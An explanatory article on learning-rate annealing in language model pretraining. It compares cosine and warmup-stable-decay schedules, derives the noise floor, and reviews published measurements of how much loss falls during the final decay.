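# Learning-rate annealing and late capability gains in language model pretraining

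## Learning-rate schedules and mid-run checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, in many thousands of small steps to improve its predictions. The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards zero before the main part of training ends, which is called annealing or decay. As the rate falls, the model predicts text better and its test scores tend to rise, so a copy saved before the fall can look weaker than the final model from the same run. How much weaker depends first on the schedule, the rule that sets the learning rate at each step.

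### Training stages, and why developers test early

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The measure of its error is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models would have a loss of about 11.8. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. These models ended at a loss of about 2.0, which means they gave the right token a probability of roughly 14% (as a geometric mean). Differences in loss between schedules are small on this scale,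 often 0.1 or less.

A single training step, in its simplest form, is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss on the current batch of text rises fastest) and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Large runs mostly use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient before applying it, but the learning rate plays the same part there.

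The developer periodically saves the model's weights, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint can test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. MMLU, for example, covers 57 school and university subjects. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people mean by capability, but they are noisier and do not always improve as loss falls.

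Two stages follow the bulk of pretraining. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which developers use to strengthen particular subjects or lengthen the text the model can handle at once. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning or related methods. For example, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project that used 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and 1.2 trillion for mid-training, followed by post-training.

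Pretraining takes so long that developers evaluate the model before it ends, in case they want to stop the run, extend it or change the data. The LLM-jp team kept improving its text collection during training and switched to the new version after 6.3 trillion tokens. Yano and colleagues point out that developers also test models between stages and carry the best one forward. Developers that check for dangerous capabilities have a further reason to test during the run, since an earlier warning gives them more time to act.

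Some mid-run evaluations already adjust for the learning rate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA evaluated the model throughout a planned 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, using averaged weights instead of single checkpoints. Each average covered checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart in a sliding window of 500 billion tokens, and counted some checkpoints more than others to imitate the learning-rate decay still to come.

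### The cosine schedule

From the first GPT models to Meta's LLaMA, the usual choice was a cosine schedule, as the historical sketch in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows. The rate climbs from zero to its peak during a short warmup and then comes down along half a cosine wave. In the version that ends at zero, which *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) gives in this form, the rate after warmup is

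$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

with $\eta_{\max}$ the peak rate and $T$ the number of steps left after the warmup.

Ignoring warmup, a cosine schedule that decays to zero has a learning rate of 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through the run, where $\cos(\pi/4)$ is 0.707. The rate is 50% of peak at the midpoint, where the cosine is zero, then 9.5% at 80% of the run and 2.4% at 90%. Half of the total decrease, from 75% of peak to 25%, happens in the middle third of training.

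Many developers stop the descent at a floor. Yano and colleagues write the general version as

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\left(\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the floor as a share of the peak, commonly somewhere between 0 and 10%. They give 10% as the floor for Llama 3 and for OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and add that mid-training commonly takes the rate down further from wherever pretraining left it. So a checkpoint from the nominal end of pretraining may still have some annealing ahead of it.

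The formula sets the rate at every step using $T$, the length of the run, so the developer has to choose that length before the run starts. In *MiniCPM*, a report on small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the chosen length is wrong. They trained a model of 36 million weights with cosine schedules of various lengths and compared the losses after 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight. At each point, the schedule that ended there had the lowest loss. Schedules that had already reached their minimum rate did worse, as did schedules whose rate was still falling.

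### Warmup-stable-decay

Hu and colleagues had a guess about why a cosine schedule of the right length does so well: it keeps the rate high for a long time, which may help the model find a good region, and then lowers it thoroughly, which lets the model settle. If that is right, a schedule can do the two jobs one after the other. They named the result warmup-stable-decay (WSD). The shape was older than the name, since others had used it in 2022 as a "trapezoidal" schedule. For a run of $N$ steps with a warmup of $N_w$ steps and a decay phase of $N_d$ steps,

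$$\eta(n) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n}{N_w}\,\eta_{\max} & n < N_w \\[2mm] \eta_{\max} & N_w \le n \le N - N_d \\[1mm] f(n)\,\eta_{\max} & n > N - N_d \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ falls from 1 to zero, or to a small floor, and developers choose its shape. Let $x = (n-(N-N_d))/N_d$ be the share of the decay phase completed. A linear decay is $f = 1-x$. The other common shape, $f = 1-\sqrt{x}$, drops steeply at first and then flattens, so the rate halves in the first quarter of the decay phase. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, the square-root shape consistently beat the linear one, and its lead grew with longer training. Hu and colleagues used exponential decay for the MiniCPM models themselves, halving the rate every 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

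Published estimates of how long the decay phase should be cluster between 10% and 20% of the run. Hu and colleagues started decay phases of different lengths from the same stable-phase checkpoints and found that 10% of the total tokens was enough, while 2.5% was too short. In the 2024 scaling-law experiments, the benefit of a longer decay levelled off at around 20%. Watts, Li and colleagues also got their lowest pretraining loss at 20%, with models of 60 million weights, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

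*IMU-1* (2026), on training small models with little data, reports a similar comparison with less consistent results. A 20% decay reached the same training loss as cosine, 3.125, while 10% gave 3.234 and 30% gave 3.172. But a run with no decay reached 3.188, better than the run with a 10% decay. That contradicts the other experiments and looks like noise, so the ranking of 10%, 20% and 30% is not very reliable.

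These models are all small, and the best share of training to spend on decay may shrink as runs get longer. In the 2024 experiments, a square-root decay over the last 10,000 steps of a 200,000-step run (5%) nearly matched cosine. Large developers have used a larger share. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA decayed the learning rate over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens (20%). For the model's larger successor, it did so over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion (25%). Both runs used square-root decay and ended at 1% of the peak rate.

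### What the schedule does to a mid-run checkpoint

The table compares the two cosine variants with a WSD schedule that decays over the last 20% of the run. It excludes warmup and gives the learning rate as a share of its peak.

| Share of run completed | Cosine to zero | Cosine to a 10% floor | WSD, linear decay | WSD, square-root decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
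| 80% | 9.5% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| 85% | 5.4% | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 12% | 50% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% | 25% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A raw checkpoint is one saved while the learning rate is still high and tested as it is. An annealed checkpoint is one saved after the learning rate has reached its final low value. The annealing gap is the difference in loss or score between the two for the same training budget. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, every checkpoint from the stable phase is fully raw, even one saved just before the decay begins, when the run may be 80% or 90% complete. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate has already fallen most of the way by that point, and even a checkpoint from halfway through the run is partly annealed.

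The common claim that a large part of the improvement in pretraining arrives at the very end describes warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules better than cosine schedules. In a WSD run with a 10% decay phase, the whole effect of lowering the rate falls in the last tenth of training. A cosine schedule spreads the same effect over the second half of the run and part of the first, so there is a much smaller jump at the end to miss.

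However, the 2024 scaling-law experiments confirmed that every intermediate checkpoint of a cosine run performs worse than a fully annealed model trained on the same number of tokens could. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in the published loss curves of Llama 2, which Meta trained with a cosine schedule. The curves bulge upwards in the middle, where the loss is higher than it needed to be. Hu and colleagues replaced the bulge with a straight line to estimate the loss a fully annealed model would have reached at each point, though they described the estimate as rough.

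Scores from successive checkpoints also mean different things under the two schedules. If a developer tests checkpoints at 30% and 60% of a run, both have the same learning rate under WSD, so the gain between them comes from the extra training alone. Under cosine, the rate drops from 79% of peak to 35% between the two checkpoints, so the gain mixes extra training with partial annealing. Extrapolating from a WSD stable phase overestimates the final loss because it leaves out the drop that the decay will bring. Extrapolating a cosine curve past its end underestimates later loss because it assumes that the drop caused by the shrinking learning rate will continue after the rate has reached its minimum.

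### Why developers moved to WSD, and who uses it

WSD is attractive mostly because it makes a run easier to extend. A developer who finishes a cosine run with budget left over has no good way to continue. The final learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it makes the loss spike, after which the model recovers slowly. With WSD, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the decay, continue at the high rate for as long as the data and money last, and then decay again. Hu and colleagues tried this, and the extended run ended at the same loss as a cosine run planned for the longer length from the start.

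Reusable checkpoints also reduce the compute needed for research. To measure how loss depends on model size and amount of data, Hu and colleagues trained one model at each of six sizes and started six separate decays from each model's stable-phase checkpoints. With cosine schedules, the same grid would have taken 36 runs from scratch. The stated reason for adopting WSD in *IMU-1* is that developers can train a stable-phase checkpoint on newly prepared text before the final decay.

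Models trained at a constant rate with a final decay do not seem to be worse than those trained with a cosine schedule, and the method would have persuaded few developers if they were. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a model with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 46.26 on a combined set of benchmarks with a cosine schedule ending at 10% of peak. With a constant rate and a 20% decay, it scored 46.20 when the decay was linear and 46.23 when it had a square-root shape.

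Developers now also use the decay phase to introduce their best data. Hu and colleagues mixed instruction-style examples into it, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated text during Index-1.9B's decay, which lasted 400 billion tokens. In such runs, both the lower learning rate and the better data contribute to the rise at the end, and the headline scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

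*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes WSD as popular in language model pretraining and cites two very large Chinese models trained with it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra and the Index models were also trained with it. WSD is now common in research too. *Monarch-Muon* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way of training, uses it in two set-ups, with the decay in the last 10% of steps in one and the last 20% in the other.

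Cosine schedules are still used in pretraining. Watts and colleagues give cosine as the standard recipe behind OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. It also remains common for fine-tuning, where the developer knows the number of steps in advance and the main objection to it does not apply. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, for example, uses WSD for every pretraining run and cosine for every fine-tuning run.

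Outsiders cannot look up the learning-rate schedule for many of the strongest models because, as Liu and colleagues complain, the developers do not disclose the full training process. An outside tester who receives a checkpoint "from 85% of the way through" should therefore ask which schedule the run follows and when its decay phase begins. Depending on the answer, the learning rate at that checkpoint could be anywhere from 5% to 100% of its peak.

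## Why loss falls when the learning rate falls

Each training step computes the gradient from one batch of text, a tiny sample of the training data. The step therefore moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one, and the learning rate multiplies both parts. At a high rate the weights move quickly, but they also keep jumping around the best values within reach, which adds to the loss. A model with one or two weights is enough to calculate how much it adds.

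### The noise floor

Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0, and suppose that the loss rises as a parabola on either side:

$$L(w) = L_{\min} + \tfrac{h}{2}\,w^2$$

The number $h$ is the curvature, and a larger $h$ means steeper sides. The true gradient at $w$ is $hw$. A batch gives $hw + \xi$, where $\xi$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. One step at learning rate $\eta$ then gives

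$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(h w_t + \xi_t) = (1-\eta h)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

So each step pulls the weight towards 0 by a fraction $\eta h$ of its distance and also knocks it sideways by $\eta\xi_t$. Squaring both sides and averaging over the possible errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}^2] = (1-\eta h)^2\,\mathbb{E}[w_t^2] + \eta^2 s^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the error has mean zero and does not depend on $w_t$. After enough steps the pull and the knocks balance, and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ stops changing. Setting the two sides equal and multiplying by $h/2$ gives the steady excess loss:

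$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \frac{\eta s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L] - L_{\min} = \frac{\eta s^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

Gradient noise keeps the loss above its minimum by an amount approximately proportional to $\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. The approximation holds when $\eta h$ is small, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. This excess is called the noise floor, and it remains however long training continues at that rate. Halving the learning rate halves the floor. Doubling the batch size does too, because averaging the gradient over twice as much text halves $s^2$.

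The extra loss barely depends on curvature. In a steeper direction the weight stays closer to its best value, but the same distance from that value adds more loss, and the two effects nearly cancel. Curvature does determine how long the weight takes to settle. A direction with $\eta h = 0.01$ settles within a few hundred steps, while one with $\eta h = 0.00001$ needs a few hundred thousand, which may be more than the whole run.

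Lowering the rate reduces the loss only if training continues at the lower rate. If a developer cut the rate to zero in a single step, the weight would stay where it was, with the same excess loss. The weight needs many steps at intermediate rates to move down the side of the parabola, so the decay phase needs some length.

### The slow direction

In directions with very little curvature, the weight never gets near a minimum during training. It moves down a long, gentle slope instead. Let $g$ be the steepness of that slope and suppose it hardly changes. A step at rate $\eta$ moves the weight by $\eta g$ on average and lowers the loss by $\eta g^2$, so the total progress after $n$ steps is $g^2$ times the sum of all the learning rates so far. Putting this together with the noise floors of the steep directions, numbered $j$, gives

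$$\mathbb{E}[L_n] \approx L_0 - g^2\sum_{t<n}\eta_t + \frac{\eta_n}{4}\sum_j s_j^2$$

where $L_0$ is the starting loss without any noise. Progress depends on every learning rate since the start of the run, but the noise depends only on the current one. A high rate is therefore good for progress and bad for the loss a developer measures today, which fits the guess that led Hu and colleagues to WSD.

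### A worked example

Suppose the noise floor at the peak learning rate is 0.08 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), there is no warmup, and the weights keep up with the falling rate. The table compares a cosine run that decays to zero with a WSD run that decays linearly over the last 20% of training.

| Share of run completed | Noise floor, cosine | Noise floor, WSD | Summed learning rate so far, cosine | Summed learning rate so far, WSD |
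|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.068 | 0.080 | 47% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.080 | 82% | 56% |
| 80% | 0.008 | 0.080 | 98.7% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.040 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The full 0.08 remains in the WSD run until its decay starts. In the cosine run, half of it is gone by the midpoint of training and about nine tenths by 80%.

The last two columns measure how much of each run's progress along the slow direction is complete. For the cosine schedule, the share that falls in the last fifth of the run is

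$$\int_{0.8}^{1}\left(1+\cos\pi x\right)dx = 0.2 - \frac{\sin(0.8\pi)}{\pi} \approx 0.013$$

At 80% of its length, a cosine run has only 1.3% of its summed learning rate left. In this simple model, it has almost finished learning and has almost no noise left to remove, so a checkpoint from then is close to the final model. At the same point, the WSD run still has 11% of its summed rate left and all of its noise to remove.

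The WSD run also has a larger summed learning rate, 90% of what a constant peak rate would give, compared with 50% for cosine. If the slope stayed constant, WSD would make 80% more progress at the same peak rate. Real runs end at nearly equal losses under the two schedules, so the slope must flatten as training goes on. The formula is therefore better for comparing nearby checkpoints than whole runs.

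### The river valley theory

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this picture into a theory of language model pretraining. They describe the loss as a landscape over all the weights, with a river running along the bottom of a steep valley. The loss changes slowly along the river and quickly up the hillsides. They divide the loss into a river component, which is the loss at the river's level, and a hill component, which is the extra loss from being up on the hillside.

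They assume that the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature, and that the curvature in every other direction, up the hillsides, is larger by a clear margin. They also assume that the river turns slowly. A number $\kappa$, below 0.01, limits how fast its direction changes relative to the steepness of the valley.

Wen and colleagues first prove that, without noise, gradient descent that starts on the river stays close to it and, after $k$ steps at rate $\eta$, has moved about as far as a smooth flow along the river moves in time $\eta k$. The error in this pace is at most $30\kappa$ plus a term that grows with the rate. At the largest $\kappa$ they allow, the $30\kappa$ term reaches 30%, so the guarantee is tight only when the river is nearly straight.

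For training with noise, the proof assumes that the river is exactly straight, that the random errors push only across the valley and that the learning rate is small enough. The weights still move along the river at a pace proportional to the rate, but they no longer settle at the bottom. The expected loss is the loss at the river plus a hill component of $(d-1)\,\eta\sigma^2/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. That is twice the sum of the floors derived above, because the proof mistakenly drops the factor of ½ in front of the quadratic. The main result, that the hill component rises in proportion to the rate, holds despite this error.

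For the decay phase, they use the schedule that lowers the loss fastest on a quadratic. It halves the rate immediately, then increases the reciprocal of the rate by a constant amount at every step. On the one-weight model, this divides the excess loss by $1+\eta h k/2$ after $k$ steps, where $\eta$ is the rate before the decay. With $\eta h = 0.01$, a tenfold reduction takes 1,800 steps. Their theorem for this phase bounds the hill component by an amount proportional to the current rate, while the river component keeps falling as the sum of the rates grows.

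Wen and colleagues then looked for the valley in a real model. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They started a second run from the 20-billion checkpoint and lowered the rate over the next 5 billion tokens. For each run, they tested models on the straight line between the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens, for example with every weight halfway between its two values.

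Along the line between the two constant-rate checkpoints, the loss dipped and rose again. Between the start and end of the decay, it fell smoothly. The one-weight model also gives a dip, because the midpoint of two checkpoints at unrelated points on the hillsides has half the variance and so half the excess loss. Averaging checkpoints can stand in for decay for the same reason. The experiment is good evidence for the hillsides, though it covers only one small model and one pair of checkpoints in each phase. It is weaker evidence for the river, because weights jumping around inside an ordinary round bowl would produce the same dip.

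### Which tokens the model learns in each phase

Wen and colleagues suggest that language models have steep and slow directions because some tokens are more predictable than others. A large step that makes the model more confident does no harm when only one token can come next, as in a statement of fact. But when many continuations are plausible, the model has to learn the right probability for each, and a large step overshoots.

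They test this on an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They measure a city's uncertainty by

$$U = 1-\sum_j P_j^2$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of name $j$. At the best setting of the weights, the total curvature for that city equals $U$. A city where 95% of residents share one name and 5% share another has a curvature of 0.095, while a city with ten equally common names has 0.9. The variance of the gradient from one sampled name is also $U$ at that point, so the steep directions are the noisy ones too. This fits the noise floor, which comes from exactly those directions.

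A toy model trained on this language with WSD reproduced the familiar curve, in which loss stays high until the decay and then drops. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on sentences naming each city and a resident, once at a constant learning rate and once with decay. Decay helped more on the more uncertain cities, with a rank correlation of 0.388, but made the model slightly worse on the predictable ones.

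They conclude that the model learns predictable tokens in the stable phase and uncertain ones in the decay phase. If this held for real text, a raw checkpoint would already have learned most of its facts, and annealing would improve recall scores less than it improves the loss. But the evidence is a moderate correlation on artificial sentences, in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It justifies testing facts and other skills separately, but it doesn't reliably predict which scores will rise.

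### A model without a river

The river valley theory relies on a gap between steep and slow directions, but Li and colleagues find that WSD has an advantage even without this gap. They study regression with a quadratic loss whose curvatures fall off smoothly as a power law. They measure training time by the sum of the learning rates, which they call intrinsic time, because progress depends on that sum, as it does along the slow direction in the river valley theory.

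Leaving aside the error that no amount of training removes and the error from the model's limited size, their formula for the loss at intrinsic time $t$ is, up to constant factors,

$$e(t) + \int_0^t K(t-z)\,\left[e(z)+\sigma^2\right]\gamma(z)\,dz$$

Here $e(t)$ is the loss that would remain if training had no noise, $\gamma(z)$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size at time $z$, and $K$ describes how quickly the effect of noise from earlier steps fades. The first term falls as $(1+t)^{-a}$, where $a$ is larger for easier tasks. $K$ falls as $(1+t)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$, where $\beta$ sets how quickly the curvatures decrease.

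With $\beta=2$, the contribution of noise falls to 3% of its original size after 9 units of intrinsic time and to 0.1% after 99. The noise in the current weights therefore also depends on past learning rates, because noise decays more slowly along flatter directions. A one-weight model has only one curvature, so it doesn't reproduce this slow decay.

The formula also gives a reason to prefer decay that is not tied to one training length. At a constant rate $\eta$ with $D$ training examples, the first term shrinks as $(\eta D)^{-a}$ and the noise term stays proportional to $\eta$. The best constant rate balances the two terms, so the excess loss shrinks as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. For $a=1$ and $\beta=2$ that is $D^{-1/2}$, while WSD reaches $D^{-2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ten times as much data divides the excess loss by about 3.2 at the best constant rate and by about 4.6 with WSD.

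Li and colleagues fitted the formula to loss curves from language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. But their proofs cover only the regression problem and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training step used in the derivations above.

### Bias and variance in the decay phase

If a decay phase both removes noise and adds progress, its shape should control the balance between them. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) measured that balance in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a model with 210 million weights at a constant learning rate for 26,400 steps (2.7 billion tokens), then ran many different decays to zero from that checkpoint, each over the last 20% of a 33,000-step run.

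For each shape of decay, they trained several copies of the model on the same data in different random orders. They also trained nine reference models with a much longer decay, up to step 59,400, and averaged their weights into a single better model $m^*$. Let $m_i$ be the copies for one shape, $\bar m$ the model made by averaging their weights, and $L$ the loss on text held back from training. They split the copies' average shortfall into two parts:

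$$\overline{L(m_i)} - L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\overline{L(m_i)}-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Variance is the loss from the copies ending in different places, which corresponds to the noise left on the hillsides. Bias is how far the average of the copies is still behind the longer-trained reference, which corresponds to the distance left along the river.

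The table compares five of the shapes, where $x$ is the share of the decay phase completed. The middle columns follow from the formulas, and the last column reports what Dremov and colleagues found.

| Decay shape | Rate after 90% of the phase, as share of the constant rate | Summed rate over the phase, as share of the constant rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $1-x^2$ | 19% | 67% | High variance, low bias |
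| Mirror cosine, $2(1-x)-\frac{1+\cos\pi x}{2}$ | 18% | 50% | High variance, low bias |
| Lowered linear, $0.7(1-x)$ | 7% | 35% | Balanced, among the lowest losses |
| Square root, $1-\sqrt{x}$ | 5% | 33% | Balanced, among the lowest losses |
| Lowered linear, $0.1(1-x)$ | 1% | 5% | Low variance, high bias |

The two-term formula predicts this pattern. Shapes that keep the rate high make more progress but leave more noise at the end, while a shape that immediately drops the rate to a tenth removes the noise but then makes little progress. The two best shapes have almost the same summed rate. Dremov and colleagues conclude that the square-root shape has no special property and is one of several that balance progress and noise well. They found the same pattern with a smaller model of 60 million weights and with different training text.

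They also looked for the valley directly by plotting the loss over a two-dimensional slice of weight space. One axis runs from the checkpoint before the decay to the final model, and the other follows ten ordinary training steps. The plots show a valley along the first axis at the start of the decay, a less distinct one halfway through, and only a basin at the end. The ten training steps point almost at right angles to the first axis, which is consistent with the model mostly bouncing across the valley while drifting slowly along it.

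These plots support the river valley picture more directly than the interpolation experiment does, but they also raise a difficulty for it. According to the theory, loss drops during decay mostly because the model descends from the hillside to the river, whereas in the plots the line from the start to the end of the decay runs along the valley. Either the model does move along the river during decay, or a two-dimensional slice cannot distinguish that movement from a descent spread over millions of steep directions.

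Another of their measurements fits the noise-floor model well. At the start of the decay, each new gradient pointed slightly against the recent average of past gradients, and by the end it pointed slightly in the same direction. The one-weight model implies the initial opposition. At a steady learning rate, each random knock pushes the weight away from its best value and the next gradient partly undoes it, so successive gradients are negatively correlated. When the rate falls faster than the weight can settle, the weight is farther from its best value than it would be once settled at the new rate, so successive gradients push it the same way, back toward that value.

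### Does decay reveal progress or add to it?

The river valley paper's abstract describes the decay phase as revealing progress that noise had hidden. But under the paper's theorem, the river component also improves during decay. The two-term formula includes both effects and shows how much of the drop in loss comes from each.

Suppose that, at the constant peak rate, the slow direction in the worked example's WSD run would have lowered the loss by 0.03 nats over the last fifth of training. A linear decay halves the summed learning rate over that period, so the slow direction contributes only 0.015. Removing the noise contributes another 0.08, for a total fall of 0.095 during the decay. The noise had been hiding progress the run had already made, so 84% of the fall is earlier progress. The annealing gap is smaller, at 0.065, because it compares the annealed model with one that trained at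 the peak rate for the same number of steps and gained the full 0.03.

The interpolation experiment is the best evidence that much of the drop in loss is available before the learning rate falls. A model halfway between two raw checkpoints had a lower loss than either, with no training steps at a low rate. Dremov and colleagues found that the very last batches of a decay have little effect on the model because the rate is almost zero by then, which also suggests that the model learns little new at the end of the decay.

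The best evidence that decay does more than remove noise comes from WSD-S, a schedule Wen and colleagues designed to exploit the progress made during decay. When training continues, ordinary WSD discards the decay phase, while WSD-S raises the learning rate again and continues from the annealed checkpoint. Wen and colleagues compared the two at equal total compute on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. WSD-S was consistently better at around 200 billion tokens and did worse only in the smallest comparison. If decay only removed noise, keeping the decay steps would not help later training.

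The first part of the drop matters more when testing a model in the middle of a run. A raw checkpoint from the stable phase has already learned most of what the annealed model will learn. It falls short mainly because of noise, which a short learning-rate decay can remove without the rest of the planned training.

### Where the quadratic model stops being a guide

The derivations assume plain SGD, whereas AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If noise dominates the gradient in a steep direction, that size is about $s$, so the effective rate is $\eta/s$ and the floor becomes

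$$\frac{\eta}{s}\cdot\frac{s^2}{4} = \frac{\eta s}{4}$$

With AdamW, the floor is still proportional to the learning rate, but it grows with the noise's standard deviation instead of its variance, so doubling the batch size lowers it by only about 30%. Along the slow direction, where the gradient is steady, AdamW moves the weight by about $\eta$ per step however gentle the slope is, so progress still depends on the sum of the learning rates.

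Two runs with the same learning-rate schedule can have different drops in loss at the end, because the drop also depends on AdamW settings that the simple model leaves out. Two of these settings control how long past gradients and their sizes influence the updates. When Dremov and colleagues raised them from 0.9 and 0.95 to about 0.97 and 0.98 during the decay, the worst decay shape did about as well as the best shape had with the usual values. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, slightly hurt the square-root shape but helped some of the high-variance ones.

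A fixed quadratic also has the same curvature everywhere, while a neural network's curvature changes as its weights do. Wen and colleagues cite work in which large learning rates steer training towards flatter regions, and an effect of this kind seems to be needed to explain one of their own results. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 50 billion tokens, some with cosine and some with WSD-S, and then continued each for another 50 billion. The two schedules can reach similar losses in the first half, which in the river valley theory puts the models at about the same point along the river. The models should then do equally well in the second half, but those trained with WSD-S were consistently better. Wen and colleagues suspect that too long at a low learning rate does hidden damage to a model's ability to keep learning, though they do not identify the damage.

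Training at a high constant rate also produces sudden spikes in the loss, which the quadratic model, with its steady noise, does not reproduce. In one comparison, a decay that began just after a spike ended with a loss 0.02 higher than one that began when the loss was steadier. That difference is a quarter of the noise floor in the worked example, so the timing of a decay can distort an estimate of the annealing gap.

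The theory also covers only loss. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Dremov and colleagues measured benchmark scores during the decay, and the formulas give no way to convert a drop of 0.08 nats into a change in benchmark score. To see what changes inside the model, Dremov and colleagues trained simple predictors on each layer's output at intervals during the decay. The final layers improved the most, but the team reported no useful conclusions about why.

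## How much of the gain arrives in the decay phase

In published comparisons, the annealing gap is roughly 2% to 6% of the loss and zero to two points on an average of benchmark scores. Training curves often show much bigger jumps near the end of a run, but many developers also change the training text while lowering the learning rate, so those jumps combine two effects.

The gain during the decay phase includes progress the model would have made anyway at the high learning rate, even when the training text stays the same. Measuring the annealing gap therefore takes two runs with the same budget, one with a decay and one without.

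### The gap in loss

Yano and colleagues trained such pairs at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, using Meta's Llama 3 architecture and a public collection of educational web text. Every run lasted 80,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. At each size, one model kept that rate to the end, and six others lowered it along a cosine, along a straight line starting right after the warmup, or with WSD over the last 25% of the run. Each of these three schedules ended at zero in one model and at 10% of the peak in another. The smaller models trained on about 350 billion tokens. The team reports 500 billion for the larger ones, but 80,000 steps at the batch size they list come to about a trillion.

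At 1 billion weights, the constant-rate model ended with a loss of 2.431 on held-out text. The best decayed model, which used WSD to zero, reached 2.360, which is 0.071 nats (2.9%) lower. At 8 billion weights, the constant-rate model ended at 2.119 and the best decayed model, which used a straight-line decay to zero, ended at 1.992, which is 0.127 nats (6.0%) lower. At this size, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token was 13.6% for the decayed model and 12.0% for the constant-rate model. The shape of the decay mattered much less than whether the rate decayed at all, since the six decayed models of each size finished within 0.02 nats of each other.

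*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain from decay hardly varied in diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and turn all of it into text over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. Decaying the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training lowered their loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points. This loss is an upper bound on the usual one, so its absolute values can't be compared with those of ordinary models.

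They measured this on models of 25 million and 85 million weights. In one set of runs they fixed the number of tokens, varied the batch size and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size, with and without a decay. In another they compared the loss with and without a decay at different points along a single run. The decay shifted the loss by about the same proportion each time and did not change the best batch size or learning rate. The proportion also seemed to hold for their largest models, with 3 billion and 10 billion weights. That check is weaker because they had no matching constant-rate runs for the large models. Instead, they extrapolated each loss curve from just before the decay across the remaining steps and compared the decayed model's loss with the extrapolation.

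The noise-floor model offers a reason why the gap stayed so steady. With an optimizer like AdamW, making the batch 64 times larger without changing the learning rate would divide the floor by eight. But von Rütte and colleagues, whose tests covered that 64-fold range, retuned the rate for every batch size. The best rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.34, so the floor would only halve. We should therefore expect a constant gap from runs with well-tuned learning rates, but not from every run.

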